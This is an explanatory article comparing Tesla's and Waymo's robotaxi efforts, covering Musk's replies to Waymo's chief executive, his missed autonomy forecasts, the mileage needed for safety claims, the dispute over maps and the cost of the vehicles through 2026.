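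Tesla published its first Robotaxi safety report on 22 October. According to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), an AI-generated brief from the Chinese site, Tesla reported 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) by 18 October with no injuries or airbag deployments. It estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes over that distance. The claim of no injuries conflicts with the hospital case in the NHTSA reports, and the brief gives no definition that would reconcile them. Outsiders have also had trouble checking Tesla's crashes because, as Fortune (2026) reported in February, the company was withholding its descriptions of them as confidential business information, although Motorhead could read some by November.

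### How many miles a safety claim needs

If crashes happen independently, a fleet must drive about 3/r miles without one to claim with 95% confidence that its true crash rate is below r per mile. This is because the probability of having no crashes in n miles at a rate of r is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3.

Waymo's figures imply a current human benchmark of 1,026 injury crashes in 271.3 million miles, or 3.8 per million. The same method gives the benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries. The benchmark for deaths is the national average rate.

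| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 3.8 | 0.8 million |
| Airbag deployment | 1.6 | 1.9 million |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0125 | 240 million |

Elluswamy's 380,000 miles were less than half of what Tesla needed for even the most common of these events. Human drivers would have had a 24% chance of getting through them without an injury crash. (Live in the Future made it 35%, using an older and lower benchmark.)

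Tesla has since driven much further, and its injury figures now look better than its critics suggest. At the benchmark rate for human drivers, there would have been seven or eight injury crashes in the two million miles to the end of September. If Tesla had only the one in the NHTSA reports, the probability that a driver no safer than a human would do that well is below 1%. But the benchmark comes from Waymo's cities, including central San Francisco. If Tesla's quieter neighbourhoods are half as dangerous, the probability rises to about 11%, which is too high to be convincing evidence that Tesla is safer. Tesla has not driven enough miles for a useful comparison of serious injuries, even if all 10 million "autonomous" miles it announced in December were driven without a monitor.

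Beating the average human driver is also a lower standard than the one Dolgov says cameras cannot meet. To show that its injury rate was at least 82% below the human benchmark, which is Waymo's figure, Tesla would need about 4.4 million miles without an injury crash. It would also have to keep the software largely unchanged over those miles, because a record that spans several versions does not show how safe the latest one is.

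## The replies of Elon Musk and Tesla supporters

Musk replied on Twitter on Sunday 24 January 2021, two days after the interview came out: "To my surprise, Tesla has better AI hardware & software than Waymo (money)." Press copies of the tweet are dated the next day, probably because of time zones, but Tesla North's *Waymo CEO Says Tesla is ‘No Competitor at All’, Elon Musk Responds* dates it to Sunday.

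### What the tweet meant and what it answered

Most outlets printed "(money)" without explaining it. One interpretation in the press was that Musk meant Waymo's funding, which included $3 billion raised in 2020, and was professing surprise that so much money had bought worse technology. A Tesla supporter who tweets as Whole Mars Catalog joked about prices instead, putting a self-driving car at $400,000 from Waymo and $35,000 from Tesla and adding "Way mo' money, way mo' problems". Torque News' *Elon Musk Says Tesla Has Better AI Hardware & Software* also took Musk to be talking about cost. Fox Business called Musk's reply sarcastic. His surprise may have been, but his claim that Tesla had better technology was not, since he was still making it to investors four years later.

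Electrek thought "AI hardware" probably meant the chip Tesla had designed for its cars, which has circuits for running neural networks quickly. Musk's later wording supports this. In April 2025, he told investors that Tesla had an "incredible AI software team and AI hardware chip design team", according to Electrek.

In January 2021 Tesla was putting that chip in its cars as part of a computer called Hardware 3. Whether or not this computer was better than Waymo's, it was not good enough for full autonomy. Before Tesla's October 2026 earnings call, shareholders noted in a submitted question that Tesla had acknowledged this, and asked when owners would learn whether they could have a free upgrade. The question ranked fifth by the number of shares its supporters held. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that the company answered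 lower-ranked questions but skipped this one.

In the tweet, Musk disputes which company had the better technology. He does not address Krafcik's point that a Tesla needed a supervising driver, which he could hardly have denied, since Tesla itself warned that one was needed. He also does not mention sensors, which Krafcik boasted about in the published excerpts. The tweet works better as a reply to Waymo's record of the interview, in which Krafcik says that AI is the hard part and that Waymo is good at it. But Waymo apparently released that record only after Musk had tweeted.

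That week, Musk claimed that a prototype of FSD had driven him to and from a location in Los Angeles on Friday without his taking the wheel, Fox Business reported. One such trip is weak evidence that FSD can drive unsupervised, since Google's cars had managed longer routes years before they could operate without a driver.

### Musk's forecasts

Musk's answer to the point about supervision was that Teslas would soon not need it. In April 2019 he predicted that by the middle of 2020 more than a million Teslas would be reliable enough that "no one needs to pay attention", as quoted by Gizmodo Australia. In July 2020 he expected to have the "basic functionality" for Level 5 within the year. By December, Bloomberg reported, he expected full autonomy in 2021, and only in some jurisdictions.

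All three forecasts failed. By mid-2020 Tesla had not released even the supervised beta of FSD, and no customer received full autonomy in 2021. The later forecasts were little more accurate. In July 2025 Musk said Tesla would probably offer autonomous rides to half the US population by the end of the year, and in October he reduced this to eight to ten metropolitan areas. CleanTechnica's *Tesla vs. Waymo Continued, & Elon Musk’s Big 2025 Robotaxi Rollout Miss* noted that Tesla was then serving two, with an employee in every car.

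Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that Tesla now expects unsupervised FSD in customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027. Even then, owners would be adding their cars to Tesla's Robotaxi fleet, so the cars would drive themselves only where that service already runs.

The missed dates are better evidence that Musk forecasts poorly than that Tesla's method doesn't work. Teslas did begin driving without a supervisor in January 2026, but five and a half years after the first date Musk gave, and with a few cars rather than the million he had predicted.

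### Supporters and sceptics in the press

CleanTechnica's *Waymo Boss Takes Shots At Tesla & FSD* treated Krafcik's remark as the latest in a series of dismissals of Tesla. Johnna Crider, who wrote the article, recalled critics saying that the Model 3 would never come, that the Model Y was "vaporware" and that Tesla's Shanghai factory was a field of mud. She warned Waymo not to repeat the established carmakers' mistake of doubting Tesla. She disclosed that she owned less than one Tesla share.

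Her reply is dismissive, but it also argues that people who had predicted Tesla's failure had often been wrong. Her examples, however, concern building cars and factories, which other companies already knew how to do. Nobody had yet turned a driver-assistance system into full autonomy, and by January 2021 Tesla had mostly missed its target dates for doing so.

Crider took a second argument from George Hotz, the founder of the driver-assistance company comma.ai. Hotz said in 2019 that Tesla would "win Level 5" because it was collecting data from real drivers on a scale that no rival could match. He was right about the scale. By December 2025 Teslas had driven 6.7 billion miles with FSD on, according to Molla, in *Elon Musk tells Google executive that “Waymo never really had a chance”*, but Tesla still had an employee in every Robotaxi that carried passengers. Waymo had opened its driverless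 service to the public in Phoenix after little more than 20 million miles on the road, though Krafcik told the Financial Times that it had also driven billions in simulation. The ratio of more than 300 to one in road miles suggests that the quantity of data did not decide which company offered a driverless service first. It is not a fair measure of the two methods, because Tesla was attempting something harder, with cheaper sensors and no restriction to one suburb.

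CleanTechnica itself grew less confident. In its December 2025 article, editor Zachary Shahan wondered how Musk could be "so wrong so consistently" about his own speciality and compared him to the boy who cried wolf. Shahan added that a wolf eventually comes in the fable. Tesla began removing its monitors a few weeks after the article.

Other writers sided with Krafcik from the start. Jalopnik had been arguing for some time that Autopilot and FSD were only Level 2 systems, and its writer was pleased to find Waymo's chief executive "on the same page". He agreed that Tesla could not simply keep improving them into a fully autonomous system, because he had not yet seen Tesla solve the problem of what happens when the system fails and has to hand over control. He added that he had not seen Waymo demonstrate a solution either. This was too generous to Tesla, because Waymo's cars in Phoenix had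 nobody to hand over to and so already had to be able to slow down and stop by themselves.

Input, a technology site, did not predict whether Tesla or Waymo would win. It said Tesla could dominate if Waymo's expensive equipment turned out to be unnecessary, which was what Musk was betting on.

### The dispute about maps

Before the interview, Musk had called Waymo's technology "fragile" because it worked only in one mapped area of Arizona, and had said that a Tesla could drive in places entirely new to it, according to *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Tech Is More Advanced Than Tesla FSD, Others* (Nedelea, 2020). Andrej Karpathy, then head of Tesla's AI team, warned the industry not to rely on lidar maps for "global deployment".

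techAU, which also insisted that the two companies were competitors, made the fullest version of this case in the article that Self Driving Cars 360 reposted. It called HD maps "inherently fragile" because streets change and somebody then has to map them again. It also thought Waymo could spend ten years mapping one city after another. Tesla's cameras and learned vision would instead cope with "virtually all environments", much as a driver uses experience of other bends to take an unfamiliar one. techAU admitted that this was much harder to build, but expected it to spread much faster once it worked.

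Waymo had already responded to the criticism that its approach was fragile, as a reader pointed out under the repost. Waymo (2020) explained that it adds speed limits, lane lines and traffic signals to the lidar recording of each street, and tests the map before sending it to the fleet. If a car's sensors then show that the road has changed, the car can reroute itself and report the change to the operations centre and the other cars. Employees check some of the updates. An outdated map is therefore a problem mainly for the first car to reach the roadworks, which can still rely on its sensors. In Understanding AI's *Elon Musk wants to dominate robotaxis* (2024), Dolgov said that Waymo's cars drove through drastically altered construction zones hundreds, if not thousands, of times a day.

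Mapping a city is also fairly cheap. Understanding AI estimated that mapping the 43,000 lane-miles of the San Francisco area would cost around $2 million, about the price of twenty Waymo cars. The estimate assumed $50 a lane-mile, which Understanding AI considered conservative.

By late 2026 techAU's predictions had a mixed record. Customers can use supervised FSD on almost any road, as techAU expected, but Tesla's driverless service is still confined to parts of seven cities. In October Lambert described most of the zones as small slices, where the cars keep to low-speed routes and largely stay off highways. The Miami zone covered mostly West Miami and a strip of suburbs beyond it. Waymo expanded city by city, as techAU predicted, and had reached 11 cities by June. Tesla has also expanded city by city, even though it does not depend on HD maps.

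Waymo's need for confidence in each new city is a likelier constraint than maps. In a Financial Times interview, McGee asked Krafcik what would happen if Waymo launched the next day in every city where it was testing. Krafcik did not mention maps, but said that each place had its own challenges and that Waymo wanted the same confidence there as it had in Phoenix. Tesla seems to need local knowledge as well. *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’* (Price, 2026) reported that Tesla's expansion plans include screening for dangerous railway crossings.

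techAU has a better case on speed. Tesla took its unmonitored service from one city to seven in less than ten months, whereas Waymo was in only four cities four years after it opened fully in Phoenix. How much of this Tesla owes to doing without HD maps is hard to say, because it also builds its own cars and its zones are small.

Tesla has meanwhile decided to make its own maps. In October 2026 a shareholder complained that FSD still had trouble with speed limits, parking and routes, and asked why Tesla relied on other companies' maps. Elluswamy agreed that it shouldn't, and said Tesla was building its own from data its fleet collects. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla now says it needs its own maps for FSD*, concluded that Tesla's fleet was now doing the same job as Waymo's. That slightly overstates the similarity, because Tesla would use its maps for tasks such as finding the right parking entrance,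 while Waymo will not run its cars without a map. But the decision is awkward for Musk, who spent years calling systems that rely on maps brittle.

### What the cars cost

Whole Mars Catalog's joke used a figure of $400,000, about four times Krafcik's figure for a Waymo car. Torque News used a more reasonable $120,000 and compared it with a $25,000 car that Tesla planned to launch within two years.

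Krafcik answered by spreading the cost over the miles each car would drive. He told the Financial Times that Waymo's equipment cost roughly as much as the car it went on, and that each car would drive between 300,000 and a million miles, which made the expense "relatively trivial". On Torque News' figures, a Waymo costs $95,000 more than a Tesla. Over a million miles, that is less than 10 cents a mile, or about a twentieth of a $2 fare. Over 300,000 miles, it is 32 cents a mile, or about a sixth of the fare, which would not be trivial for a company trying to undercut its rivals.

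In April 2025, when an investor asked about Waymo, Musk again criticized its cars as too expensive. He said each "costs way more money" and guessed that a Tesla cost 20% or 25% as much. Krafcik replied that sensors had a "trivial cost-per-mile impact" over a robotaxi's life and brought "massive quantifiable safety benefits". Electrek objected that most of the price difference came from Waymo buying finished cars and converting them in small numbers, which is probably right, though Musk had mentioned low volume himself. Understanding AI estimated that the lidar cost thousands of dollars per car, perhaps tens of thousands, and guessed that the conversion cost about $50,000. Waymo could save much of the conversion cost if carmakers installed its equipment on the assembly line. Fortune (2025) reported that Ford, unlike Musk, considered lidar important, even though it also has to build cars at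 a price people will pay.

In 2025 the cost argument was also premature, because Tesla's robotaxis carried employees as monitors. If a monitor earns $20 an hour and the car averages 15 miles an hour, the monitor costs $1.33 a mile, several times what Tesla saves per mile on the car. Cost began to favour Tesla only when the company removed the monitors. Even without monitors, both companies have to pay for cleaning, charging, repairs and remote staff.

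### "Never a real contest"

In December 2025 Jeff Dean, the chief scientist of Google DeepMind, wrote on X that Tesla had driven far fewer rider-only miles than Waymo, which had driven 96 million by then. Musk replied that Waymo "never really had a chance against Tesla" and that this would be "obvious in hindsight". Molla counted about 30 Tesla robotaxis in Austin and 120 in the Bay Area at the time, against more than 2,500 Waymo vehicles. Electrek's *Elon Musk delusionally claims Waymo ‘never had a chance’ against Tesla* noted that Tesla had not driven a single rider-only mile. The closest equivalent Dean found was the 50,000 miles that new Teslas had driven by themselves from the end of the production line to the factory car park.

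Musk predicted that a software update would one day turn millions of customers' cars into robotaxis. The idea is not absurd, since Waymo has no comparable fleet to convert. But customers' cars have not become robotaxis, and those with Hardware 3 would need a new computer to do so.

By October 2026, Musk could cite Tesla's own driverless miles. Early that month he called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" while promoting an update meant to help Tesla's robotaxis detect animals at night. Then, as Lambert reported, X user Jason Scharf posted the chart of driverless miles in Austin and suggested the battle for the city "might already be over". Musk replied, "It was never a real contest". Scharf was writing only about Austin, and Waymo was still driving far more miles nationally. Musk's "never" also includes the five years that Waymo carried passengers without a driver before Tesla did.
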